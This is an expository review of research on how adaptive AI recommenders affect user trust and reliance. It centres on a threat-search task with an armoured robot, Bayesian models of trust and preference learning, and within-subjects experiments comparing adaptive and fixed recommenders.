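# Adaptive AI recommenders and user trust: what adaptation does to trust, and how trust calibration is measured

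## Trust, reliance and calibration

An AI recommender proposes an action, an item or an answer and leaves the final choice to a person. Shopping sites, clinical decision aids and chat assistants all work this way at least some of the time. Some recommenders follow a fixed strategy, in which designers decide in advance which preferences the advice should serve and nothing the user does changes the strategy. Others follow an adaptive strategy, learning the user's preferences during use and recommending accordingly. Researchers have asked whether adaptation makes people trust a recommender more, and the answers depend a good deal on what they count as trust. In everyday speech the word can mean several different things, and a simple search task helps to distinguish them.

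### A search with an armoured robot

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that searches a town for threats, one building at a time. At each building, a recommender advises the human searcher whether to send an armoured robot in first. The robot protects the searcher from injury, but deploying it takes time. The searcher makes the final decision. In the simulated version of the task, injury and delay each carry a ten-point penalty. The searcher and the recommender each multiply these penalties by their own reward weights, which represent the relative importance of avoiding injury and saving time.

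Suppose the searcher puts a weight of 0.8 on health and 0.2 on time, while the recommender uses 0.6 and 0.4. A drone scans the next building and reports a 50% chance of a threat. By the searcher's weights, going in unprotected has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4, and sending the robot has a loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she should send the robot. By the recommender's weights, the losses are 3 and 4, so it advises her to go in unprotected. The scan and the arithmetic are sound, but the advice suits someone who gives more weight to time than she does.

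| Term | Meaning | In the search |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The user's attitude that the recommender will help in an uncertain situation | Her confidence, before the door opens, that the advice will serve her |
| Trustworthiness | How far the recommender deserves trust for the task in hand | How reliably the advice suits someone with her priorities |
| Reliance | Behaviour in which the recommendation shapes the user's choice | She leaves the robot behind because of the advice |
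| Compliance | Giving way to a recommendation for any reason, with or without trust | She leaves it behind because she is too tired to argue |
| Agreement | The final choice is the recommended one, whatever the cause | She leaves it behind |
| Switching | Changing an initial choice to the recommended one after seeing the recommendation | She had meant to send it, and then does not |
| Team performance | What person and recommender achieve together | Injuries and minutes over the whole mission |

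Any of these can change while the others stay the same. If the searcher had already decided to send the robot and the recommender then advises it, the agreement count rises even though the advice had no effect. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* against inferring influence from agreement. They add that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. A software update can improve the recommender without changing trust, because the searcher has not yet seen the better advice. A lucky run of empty buildings will raise team performance even if nothing else changes.

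Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, define team performance as the total reward that the team collects during the mission, and they record final trust separately. The total reward depends on how much weight each outcome gets, so a commander who judges a mission by time and a searcher who judges it by injuries can disagree about whether it went well.

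The literature on alarms uses "compliance" and "reliance" in a different sense. In Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent.

### Trust as an attitude

The definition of trust in the table comes from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on automation. Earlier writers had treated trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or a kind of behaviour. To distinguish these, Lee and See used a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it.

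Lee and See list several factors that can affect whether trust leads to reliance: workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation, lack of time and, above all, the person's confidence in her own ability. A searcher who fully trusts the recommender may still go in unprotected because the armoured robot is two streets away. A veteran may overrule advice she thinks is quite good because she thinks her own judgement is better. If trust meant following the advice, both choices would count as distrust.

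Not everyone has adopted this usage. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is closer to an intention. Raees and Papangelis report that some researchers treat what people do with advice as "demonstrated trust". A study that measures only demonstrated trust cannot show whether trust and reliance differ, because it uses the same measure for both.

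Reliance also affects trust. People who never use a system learn little about it, so they have few chances to overcome their distrust. Lee and See think this may be one reason why trust in an automatic controller doesn't fully recover after the controller improves. The problem should be milder for a recommender like the one in the search task, because the searcher sees the advice even when she ignores it, and she finds out whether the building held a threat whichever way she went in.

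Lee and See also identify three things people base their trust on: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether that fits the user's own aims). The mismatched weights in the search are fundamentally a problem of purpose. But the searcher experiences them as a problem of performance, because the advice keeps sending her into danger, and she may well blame the scanner.

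### How well trust fits

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's actual capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes more capable automation from less capable automation, and it is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, a person trusts particular parts of a system to different degrees, so the searcher could believe the drone's threat estimate and still discount the advice based on it. With high temporal specificity, her trust follows changes in capability as they happen.

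An adaptive recommender makes temporal specificity harder to achieve. If it needs a dozen buildings to learn the searcher's weights, its advice is worse at the start of the mission than at the end. A constant level of trust will then be too high early on and too low later, even if it is right on average.

Averages can also hide poor discrimination, which is the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones case by case. Suppose that 70 of 100 recommendations suit a searcher, and that she judges this rate correctly and follows 70, but picks them at random. On average, she will follow 49 good recommendations and 21 bad ones, and reject 21 good and 9 bad. She will then have responded correctly to 58 recommendations, compared with 70 if she had followed them all.

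Lee and See therefore advise designing for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from *trustable* automation, whose capabilities people can judge well enough to rely on it when they should. The two can conflict because the algorithms that perform best are sometimes very hard to understand. A simpler, less capable system may then serve the user better. Adaptive recommenders seem likely to face this trade-off, since the learning that fits the advice to the user also changes the system's behaviour as she uses it.

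### Misuse and disuse

The standard terms for inappropriate reliance come from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. They called overreliance on automation misuse, and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They called neglecting or underusing automation disuse. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it.

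Lee and See give an example of each of the first two. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse often to false alarms, and false alarms to designers who overlook how rare the danger is. For example, a detector might catch every threat and sound wrongly in only 5% of buildings without one. If one building in a hundred holds a threat, the detector will sound about six times per hundred buildings, and five of those alarms will be false. A searcher who has seen mostly false alarms may start to ignore the detector, which leaves her unprotected in the building that does hold a threat.

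Research on AI advice applies these ideas to individual recommendations. Over-reliance is following incorrect advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. These terms describe what users do, which is not enough to establish how much they trust the system. Overtrust can lead to over-reliance, but a deadline can too. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and noted that it is frequently confused with appropriate reliance. One early study cited in the review defined trust calibration as the relation between the user's reliance and the system's reliability, which leaves out the user's attitude.

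All of these definitions need a standard of correctness, which is not always available. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A decision aid recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The advice was correct about distance, but distance may have been the wrong thing to ask about, so it is unclear whether the hiker's reliance was appropriate. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is a useful goal where the options, outcomes and aims are clear from the start, but they object to using it where working those out is most of the decision.

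### What a recommender can adapt

"Adaptation" covers at least three different operations, and they bear differently on whether trust is deserved.

A recommender can adapt the goals it optimises. In the search task, it would replace the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with an estimate of the searcher's own, which changes its advice. A recommender that learns her weights but doesn't optimise for them has not adapted its goals. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) includes a recommender that learns the person's preferences and uses them to predict her behaviour, but still optimises its own weights.

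A conversational assistant can also adapt the opinions it expresses, siding with the user on a disputed question. This is called sycophancy when it makes the assistant's answers less accurate.

A recommender can also adapt its wording while keeping the recommendation the same. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, divide this kind of adaptation into style (how an assistant talks to a user with a particular personality) and context (which arguments it stresses given the user's circumstances and values).

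Users cannot always tell from the advice which of these has happened. In the search example, both sets of weights favour sending the robot when a building has a 90% chance of a threat. They lead to different choices only when the chance is between 25% and about 67%. So a searcher can agree with the recommender at many buildings in a row even if their weights differ. Park and colleagues similarly distinguish advice that matches a user's decision from advice that matches the user's reasons. Someone who values time with their children may be told to turn down a promotion because that leaves them free for a bigger offer later. They agree with the decision, but the reason suggests that they may disagree with the next piece of advice.

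The evidence differs for adaptation to users' goals, adaptation to their opinions and adaptation of wording, so a result about one is a poor guide to the others. Bhat and colleagues (2024) found that adapting to users' goals helped trust when the recommender began with a poor guess about the user. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, found that people rated assistants that shared their opinions as more trustworthy. Rahman and colleagues found that arguments tailored to the user's context moved choices towards the AI's recommendation with no detectable change in trust.

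Finding out whether adaptation raises or lowers trust takes different evidence from finding out whether the resulting trust is deserved. A recommender that adopts the searcher's weights gives her better advice by her own standards, so some extra trust would be warranted. If only the wording has changed, the recommendation is no better than before, and she has little reason to trust it more. When an assistant adapts its opinions to the user's, it is harder to judge whether extra trust is warranted, because the user may be right.

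Even for goals, the second question can be hard to answer. Benk and Sokol point out that calibration presupposes a stable reference point, while an AI system may alter its user's beliefs, preferences or goals. A searcher who follows advice to move quickly through twenty buildings and comes out unhurt may begin to care less about protection. The recommender's weights would then suit her better than they did at the start, although the recommender had not changed.

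## How a recommender learns preferences and predicts trust

To adapt to the searcher, a recommender has to estimate how she weighs health against time and how much she trusts its advice, neither of which it can observe. Her choices are ambiguous evidence about both. When she leaves the armoured robot behind as advised, she may weigh health and time as the recommender does, or she may weigh them differently but trust the advice anyway.

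Bhat and colleagues deal with this by estimating the searcher's weights and trust together. They model the mission as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices where each choice affects the situation in which the next is made. Here, the situation is the searcher's current level of trust, so they call the process "trust-aware".

### The reward weights

Write a = 1 when the searcher sends the robot in first and a = 0 when she goes in without it. Write D = 1 when the building holds a threat and D = 0 when it doesn't. The reward is then

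R(a, D) = −w × h(a, D) − (1 − w) × c(a)

Here w is the weight that the searcher or the recommender puts on health, a number between 0 and 1, and 1 − w is the weight on time. The injury penalty, h, is 10 if the searcher meets a threat unprotected and 0 otherwise. The delay penalty, c, is 10 if she sends the robot and 0 otherwise.

Nobody knows D before the door opens, so choices depend on the expected reward, E[R]. If the probability of a threat is d, going in unprotected has an expected reward of −10wd, and sending the robot has a reward of −10(1 − w). Sending the robot is better when d is greater than (1 − w)/w, which gives the 25% and 67% in the earlier example. This threshold reaches 100% when w is 0.5, so someone with a weight that low or lower has no reason to send the robot, however dangerous the building looks.

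### Trust as accumulated experience

Bhat and colleagues predict trust with a method that Guo and Yang proposed in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). Most earlier studies had measured trust once, with a questionnaire at the end. Guo and Yang wanted to predict it from moment to moment, using the machine's record of successes and failures. They drew on three findings from earlier experiments: trust at any moment depends heavily on trust just before, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience.

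They represent trust, t, by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers determine its shape: α, which grows with good experiences, and β, which grows with bad ones.

t ~ Beta(α, β), with mean α / (α + β)

The mean is the predicted trust. The starting values, α₀ and β₀, stand for the attitude that the searcher brings to the mission. After each building, one of the two numbers goes up:

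after a success, α becomes α + s

after a failure, β becomes β + f

The step sizes s and f differ from person to person, and f was larger for most people in Guo and Yang's data. They illustrate this with s = 20 and f = 50. If α is 60 and β is 40, predicted trust is 0.60. One success raises it to 0.67, and one failure lowers it to 0.40. If the searcher has ten times as much experience (α = 600, β = 400), her predicted trust is still 0.60, but a success raises it only to 0.61 and a failure lowers it only to 0.57.

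If the recommender succeeds at a constant rate r, predicted trust approaches rs / (rs + (1 − r)f). With these step sizes and a success rate of 80%, this limit is about 0.62. Predicted trust would approach the success rate only if successes and failures counted equally.

Guo and Yang tested the method on 39 people who had worked with simulated surveillance drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Given each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had modified both to use only the drones' performance, so one model lacked behavioural data it normally uses. The new model fitted some people much better than others. Guo and Yang called those whose trust swung widely "oscillators" and those whose trust stayed very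 low "disbelievers".

A drone's threat report is either right or wrong, but advice that trades health against time needs some other definition of success. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, defined it by reward. Once the outcome is known, the advice has succeeded if following it would have earned more than doing the opposite. Later versions use the searcher's own weights and count a tie as a success:

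P = 1 if R(advised action, D) ≥ R(other action, D), and P = 0 otherwise

Here P, the recommender's performance at that building, is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the 2022 study, 45 participants each searched 100 houses. Their trust tended to rise after successes and fall after failures. The model's typical prediction error was 0.127.

Oddly, this definition can count advice as a success even when the person who follows it is injured. If a searcher with a health weight of 0.3 goes in unprotected, as advised, and is injured, her loss is 3. It would have been 7 if she had sent the robot, so her predicted trust goes up.

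### Following advice or deciding alone

The model also needs a rule connecting trust to behaviour. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* compared two such rules, neither of which takes the person's priorities into account. In both, the chance that she follows the robot's advice equals her trust. If she doesn't follow it, she does the opposite under the reverse-psychology rule, while under the disuse rule she ignores the robot and uses her own judgement. In that paper's simulation, using her own judgement meant putting on protective gear with a probability equal to the danger reported before the mission.

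Bhat and colleagues introduced a rule that does, which they call "bounded rationality disuse". With probability t, the searcher does as advised. With probability 1 − t, she sets the advice aside and decides for herself, which may still lead her to the recommended action. So the two probabilities are

P(accept) = t + (1 − t) × q

P(reject) = (1 − t) × (1 − q)

where q is the chance that she would pick the recommended action when deciding alone:

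q = exp(κ × E[R(advised)]) / (exp(κ × E[R(advised)]) + exp(κ × E[R(other)]))

Here, exp is the exponential function, E[R] is the expected reward calculated with her own weights, and κ is the rationality coefficient. At κ = 0 she chooses at random, and as κ grows she more reliably picks the option with the higher expected reward. "Bounded rationality" refers to the mistakes she makes at intermediate values of κ.

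### Learning the weights

Because her priorities now affect her choices, the recommender can infer her priorities from her choices. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward.

The recommender keeps a probability distribution b(w) over the searcher's possible health weights. After each choice, it updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each weight by the chance that a person with that weight would have chosen as she did:

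after an acceptance, new b(w) ∝ [t + (1 − t) × q(w)] × b(w)

after a rejection, new b(w) ∝ (1 − t) × (1 − q(w)) × b(w)

The symbol ∝ means that the recommender rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The term q(w) is the value of q for someone with health weight w. The recommender estimates her weight as the mean of the distribution, and an adaptive recommender then uses this estimate as its own weight.

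The first update needs a prior, b₀(w). In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2024) used a uniform prior, which treats all weights as equally likely, and a prior built by running the learning method on data from earlier participants and averaging the results. The, second prior was tilted towards saving health.

The last step is to choose the advice. The recommender picks the advice x with the highest value of

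Q(t, x) = E[R] + γ × E[V(t′)]

Here E[R] is the expected reward at this building, calculated with the recommender's own weights and accounting for the chance that she rejects the advice. Her trust at the next building is t′, and V(t′) is the highest expected reward from there on. The discount factor, γ, sets how much later buildings count. At the last building, only E[R] remains. Because V depends on her trust, the recommender can increase its expected reward by managing her trust as well as by giving good advice.

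### One update, worked through

Suppose a building has a 70% chance of containing a threat, κ is 1, and the searcher's health weight is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The recommender advises her to go in without the robot.

| | Health weight 0.3 | Health weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the robot | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| Loss with the robot | 7 | 3 |
| Chance of going in without it when deciding alone (q) | 99.3% | 13.0% |
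| Chance of accepting the advice at trust 0.6 | 99.7% | 65.2% |
| Chance of rejecting the advice at trust 0.6 | 0.3% | 34.8% |
| Chance of accepting the advice at trust 0.9 | 99.9% | 91.3% |
| Chance of rejecting the advice at trust 0.9 | 0.07% | 8.7% |

If her trust is 0.6 and she rejects the advice, the probability that her weight is 0.7 rises from 50% to 34.8 / (34.8 + 0.3), or about 99%. If she accepts the advice, the probability falls only to 65.2 / (65.2 + 99.7), or about 40%. If her trust is 0.9 and she accepts the advice, the probability falls to about 48%.

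An acceptance is weak evidence because a trusting searcher would probably have accepted the advice whatever her priorities were. A rejection is strong evidence at any level of trust, because the factor 1 − t applies to both weights and cancels out. But rejections become rarer as trust grows. A searcher with a health weight of 0.7 rejects this advice about 35% of the time when her trust is 0.6, and about 9% of the time when it is 0.9.

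So a recommender learns slowly from people who trust it. If every building were like this one and trust stayed constant, the recommender would need seven acceptances in a row at a trust of 0.6, or 33 at a trust of 0.9, to bring the probability of the 0.7 weight below 5%. Missions last 40 buildings, so a cautious searcher who trusts the recommender from the start may follow unsuitable advice for much of the mission before the recommender has much evidence that the advice is unsuitable.

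An error in the estimate of her weights can also cause an error in the estimate of her trust, and vice versa. After the acceptance at a trust of 0.6, the recommender estimates her health weight at about 0.46. If the building does hold a threat, the recommender calculates a loss of 4.6 from the injury, against 5.4 for sending the robot, so it records a success and raises its estimate of her trust. If her weight is really 0.7, she lost 7 from the injury and would have lost 3 by sending the robot, so her trust should have gone down. The recommender now overestimates her trust, and it will learn even less from her next acceptance. Regular trust ratings help correct this error, and Bhat and colleagues ask for one after every building.

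### What the simulations found

Bhat and colleagues ran the model with simulated searchers, whose trust parameters came from the participants in the 2022 study, and set κ to 1. They varied both parties' health weights and the share of buildings with threats.

Trust at the end of the mission fell into four regions, which broadly match the four pairings of a cautious or risk-taking searcher with a cautious or risk-taking recommender. Trust was high when the two were roughly aligned. When they were misaligned, trust could become very low, mainly if 70% of buildings held threats. If only 30% did, trust could still end up high despite the misalignment.

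The definition of success largely explains this. A recommender with a health weight below 0.5 will never advise sending the robot, at least if it considers only the current building. For a searcher with a weight of 0.7, advice not to send it succeeds whenever the building is empty and fails whenever it isn't, so it succeeds at about 70% of buildings in the safer town and 30% in the more dangerous one. She and the recommender disagree about priorities equally in both towns, but she has fewer chances to notice the disagreement in the safer one.

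However, when the recommender and the searcher were both extremely risk-averse, trust was generally very low despite their alignment. Bhat and colleagues explain that the recommender maximises expected reward, while the searcher judges it by the actual outcome. Most buildings in a safe town are empty, so sending the robot usually looks like a waste of time afterwards. They suggest that aligning only partially with such a person may be better.

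The low trust also depends on counting each recommendation as either a success or a failure, regardless of how much was at stake. Suppose both parties have a health weight of 0.95 and 30 of 100 buildings hold threats. The searcher's total loss is 50 if she always sends the robot and 285 if she never does, so the cautious advice is far better by her own weights. But the model counts 70 failures and 30 successes, because a small delay at an empty building counts as much as a serious injury avoided. If trust responded to the size of gains and losses, the result might be quite different.

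Bhat and colleagues also compared an adaptive recommender, which started from a uniform prior, with a fixed one whose health weight was 0.5. Searchers with health weights below 0.5 ended with about the same trust in both. Those with higher weights maintained their trust in the adaptive recommender but lost trust in the fixed one, especially when threats were common.

With these costs, a recommender with a seemingly neutral fixed weight of 0.5 never advises protection. The simulation therefore compares adaptation with a fixed strategy that suits cautious people very badly. A fixed weight of 0.7 would presumably have suited them much better, which would fit the experimental finding that adaptation helps when the first guess about the user is poor.

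### Does alignment raise trust by definition?

In this model, alignment is almost bound to help, because advice counts as successful when it serves the searcher's own weights, and successes raise trust. A recommender that shares her weights will usually give her more successes. The simulations can show where misalignment does the most damage, but only experiments with people can show whether they trust recommenders that share their priorities.

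Misalignment might also reduce trust in a way that doesn't depend on rewards. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a study of robots trained to work with either risk-averse or risk-seeking partners. In simulated trials, robots paired with the opposite kind of partner behaved in ways that were more surprising from the human's point of view than those paired with the kind they were trained for. A person could lose trust in a robot because she can't predict it, even if its choices turn out well.

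### Failures that differ in size

Researchers have begun to replace the all-or-nothing definition of success. *PPTP* (2025), a paper on predicting trust from physiological signals, criticises earlier Bayesian trust models for relying mainly on binary success and failure. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) supports this criticism. It found that when people worked with a robot that made mistakes, their trust depended on the severity of both the latest failure and the one before it. But in Guo and Yang's model, each failure adds the same f to β whatever its severity.

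Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, let performance vary continuously. In the simplest version of their model, the next level of trust is

T′ = A × T + B × P + G × e

where T is present trust, P is performance on a continuous scale and e stands for the environment. The coefficients A, B and G take different values depending on whether performance is above or below a threshold, so trust can fall quickly and recover slowly. Near the top and bottom of the scale, the influence of performance tapers off, which keeps trust within its limits.

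Williams and colleagues estimated the coefficients from 51 people who supervised simulated robots searching for survivors. They controlled how widely the robots spread out rather than choosing whether to take advice, so the model would need to be tested again with a recommender. The model also takes performance as given and doesn't specify how to measure it when people have different priorities.

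Another simplification is to assume that trust alone determines how often the searcher defers. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), people choose whether to make a delivery themselves or leave it to a robot, and in the model that choice depends on the difficulty of the delivery as well as on trust. This fits Lee and See's view that reliance depends on more than trust. A recommender that leaves out the other factors may mistake a searcher's fatigue for trust or for a change in her priorities.

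### More than two options

With two actions, it is easy to say what the searcher gave up by following the advice. Bhat and Shi point out that the rule for her choices extends easily to more options by adding terms to the denominator of q. The trust update is harder to extend. If the advice was the third best of ten options, it isn't clear whether her trust should rise or fall, and she may not have worked out what the other nine would have given her.

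*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) avoids the problem by using graded feedback. Its simulated travellers see the top-ranked place to spend their leisure time. They accept it with some probability and otherwise choose their own, much as in the bounded rationality disuse rule. After an accepted visit, the recommender receives a score that combines the traveller's enjoyment of the activity with the cost of the journey. It uses this score to refine its estimate of how that traveller values time. Under strict settings, it often recommends nothing to new users because its estimates are still too uncertain.

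With more options, a recommender also relies more on its assumption about how users choose. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, found that existing choice models inferred preferences well only when their assumptions matched how users chose. Their method learns users' preferences and how they choose together, and its estimates were more robust.

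Even with two options, the updated probability depends heavily on the assumed rule. In the worked update, a rejection raised the probability of the 0.7 weight to 99% partly because the costs were 10 and κ was 1. With costs of 1 and κ unchanged, the same rejection would raise it only to 59%. The searcher's priorities are the same in both cases, but the second calculation assumes she makes many more mistakes.

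*Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) describes a direct test of this kind of assumption. The researchers used responses from three environments to fit a model of how people divide their choices among several paths, then compared its predictions with people's responses in a fourth. The predictions were close, although the model could miss some unusual choices.

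### Preferences that change

The Bayesian update assumes the searcher has one health weight throughout the mission, so it gives her first choice as much influence as her latest. Suppose she rejects the advice in the worked example twice, and her true health weight then changes from 0.7 to 0.3. The two rejections have already put the odds at nearly 14,000 to 1 in favor of 0.7. The recommender will now advise sending the robot, and at buildings like the one in the example, she would have to reject that advice at least five times before the odds returned to even. Each time she accepted it, she would need more rejections.

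Two papers offer ways to follow such changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses updates of constant size, so new behaviour keeps its influence however much data came before it, and the estimate can follow a reward function that occasionally jumps. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also allows rewards to vary over time, but narrows the possible explanations by preferring those in which the rewards switch least often.

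People may also be unsure of their own preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before finding that they like thrillers best. The paper examines what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning, which depends on how that person learns.

If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best for them by copying their last action. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, under this assumption alone, no method can guarantee recovering how much the person values each action. If the person instead chooses by a rule like the formula for q, and their estimates of their own rewards converge on the truth, the observer can recover those values from how often they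 choose each action.

In the search task, if a recommender has learned only that the searcher sends the robot at a 70% threat, it can't predict what she would do at 40%. It needs her weights to do so, and the proof shows that it can't infer them without fairly strong assumptions about how she chooses.

The recommender also influences what a user can learn about her own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) models a consumer who discovers her tastes by trying goods, while a provider decides which goods or bundles to offer. Some consumption patterns reveal her preferences, while others preserve a mistaken view of them or prevent her from learning at all. For example, if two goods always arrive together, she may never find out which one she enjoys.

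A searcher who realises that the recommender is learning from her might also reject advice she finds acceptable, to influence what it learns. Bhat and colleagues' update would then overestimate how much she minded the advice, because it treats every choice as a choice about the current building. Research on this kind of teaching often assumes that the person is perfectly rational and knows exactly what the robot believes about her. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drops the second assumption and models the person's changing estimate of the robot's beliefs instead.

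Finally, recommendations can change the preferences a recommender is learning. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) cites earlier evidence that online shoppers typically follow even random recommendations. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, found that recommendations similarly influence what people say they like. They played 30 people songs that each person had already sorted into liked and disliked. Before each song, one of three recommenders, with accuracies of 80%, 50% and 20%, predicted whether the listener would like it.

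A prediction of dislike lowered ratings of liked songs by about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale, and a prediction of liking raised ratings of disliked songs by about 0.5. After Cheung and colleagues adjusted for differences between songs, predictions of dislike lowered ratings more when they came from the 80% recommender, which listeners trusted most, than when they came from the 20% one. The listeners may have deferred to the prediction when rating a song, without enjoying it any less. But a recommender that learns from ratings couldn't distinguish deference from a change in enjoyment, and would partly be learning from its own predictions.

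## Experiments comparing adaptive and fixed recommenders

Simulated searchers trust a recommender that shares their weights because they are modeled that way. Real people might not notice that a recommender shares their priorities, or they might dislike advice that keeps changing. To see how people respond, Bhat and colleagues gave the search task to students at the University of Michigan, first in a small study in 2023 and then in two larger experiments in 2024. These experiments still seem to be the most direct comparison of adaptive and fixed recommenders.

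### Three recommenders and one task

Each participant played a soldier in a video game and completed three missions of 40 buildings, each with a different recommender:

- The **non-learner** treated the participant's reward weights as identical to its own.
- The **non-adaptive learner** estimated the participant's weights from their choices. It used the estimate to judge whether its advice had succeeded and to predict trust and behaviour, but it kept its own weights when choosing what to advise.
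- The **adaptive learner** made the same kind of estimate and adopted the result as its own weights.

The first two recommenders follow a fixed strategy. They can still give different advice, because each accounts for the chance that the participant will reject its recommendation, and the non-adaptive learner should predict rejections better. Including the non-adaptive learner helps show whether any benefit comes from learning the user's weights or from acting on them.

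Trust varied widely between people in the 2022 study, so Bhat and colleagues used a within-subjects design. Every participant worked with all three recommenders, and the analysis compared each person's ratings across them. The researchers varied the order of the recommenders and did not tell participants which one they were using.

At each building, participants saw the drone's estimate of the threat, the average search time with and without the armoured robot, and the recommendation. The recommender also had some information that participants lacked about where threats were likely. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, and meeting a threat without it reduced health by five points. After each building, the mission clock stopped while participants rated their trust in the recommendations on a slider from 0 to 100.

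After each mission, participants answered nine questions about trust from a questionnaire by the automation researchers Muir and Moray. They also answered six questions about how willing they would be to rely on the recommender, and rated their workload. Bhat and Shi counted how often each participant chose the recommended action, and measured team performance as

performance = w × (% of health left) + (1 − w) × (% of time left)

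Here w is the weight on health that the participant chose on another slider just before the mission. Someone with a weight of 0.8 who finishes with 60% of their health and 20% of their time scores 52. The measure therefore weights each mission's results by the participant's own stated priorities.

### Starting without knowledge of the user

The 2023 study had 12 participants, all engineering students, and its recommenders started from a uniform prior. Trust differed between the three strategies on every measure. On the questionnaire, the adaptive learner scored higher than the non-learner (p = 0.001) and the non-adaptive learner (p = 0.014). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the strategies had the same effect. In the average slider ratings, only the difference between the adaptive learner and the non-learner was significant (p = 0.044). Participants also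 agreed with the adaptive learner most often. Bhat and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that performance had improved too, but they reported results only for trust and agreement.

One of the 2024 experiments repeated this comparison with 24 participants. There were threats in 23 of the 40 buildings, and participants had 25 minutes for each mission. The table gives the averages, with slider ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

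| Uniform prior, 24 participants | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust during the mission | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last building | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Agreements out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely (1–7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
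| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The strategies differed significantly in average trust (F(2,46) = 14.16, p < 0.001) and in agreements (F(1.58,36.44) = 25.83, p < 0.001). F compares the variation between strategies with the variation that remains after accounting for differences between people. The adaptive learner did better than both other strategies on all three measures of trust, agreements and intention to rely. Participants also reported less frustration with it and thought they had performed better.

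The two fixed strategies scored almost the same, so learning a participant's weights did little for trust unless the recommender also acted on them. Trust in both was lower after the last building than on average, which suggests that participants gradually lost confidence in them, while trust in the adaptive learner held steady. But even for the adaptive learner, average intention to rely was below the midpoint of the scale, so participants preferred it to the alternatives but were not very willing to depend on it.

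The 12-person study is probably not independent of the 24-person experiment. Bhat and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were collecting more data, and the larger experiment has the same design and kind of prior, with participants of about the same age. None of the papers reports whether the 24 participants include the original 12, but they may well. Until someone establishes otherwise, it is safer to count the two studies as one experiment.

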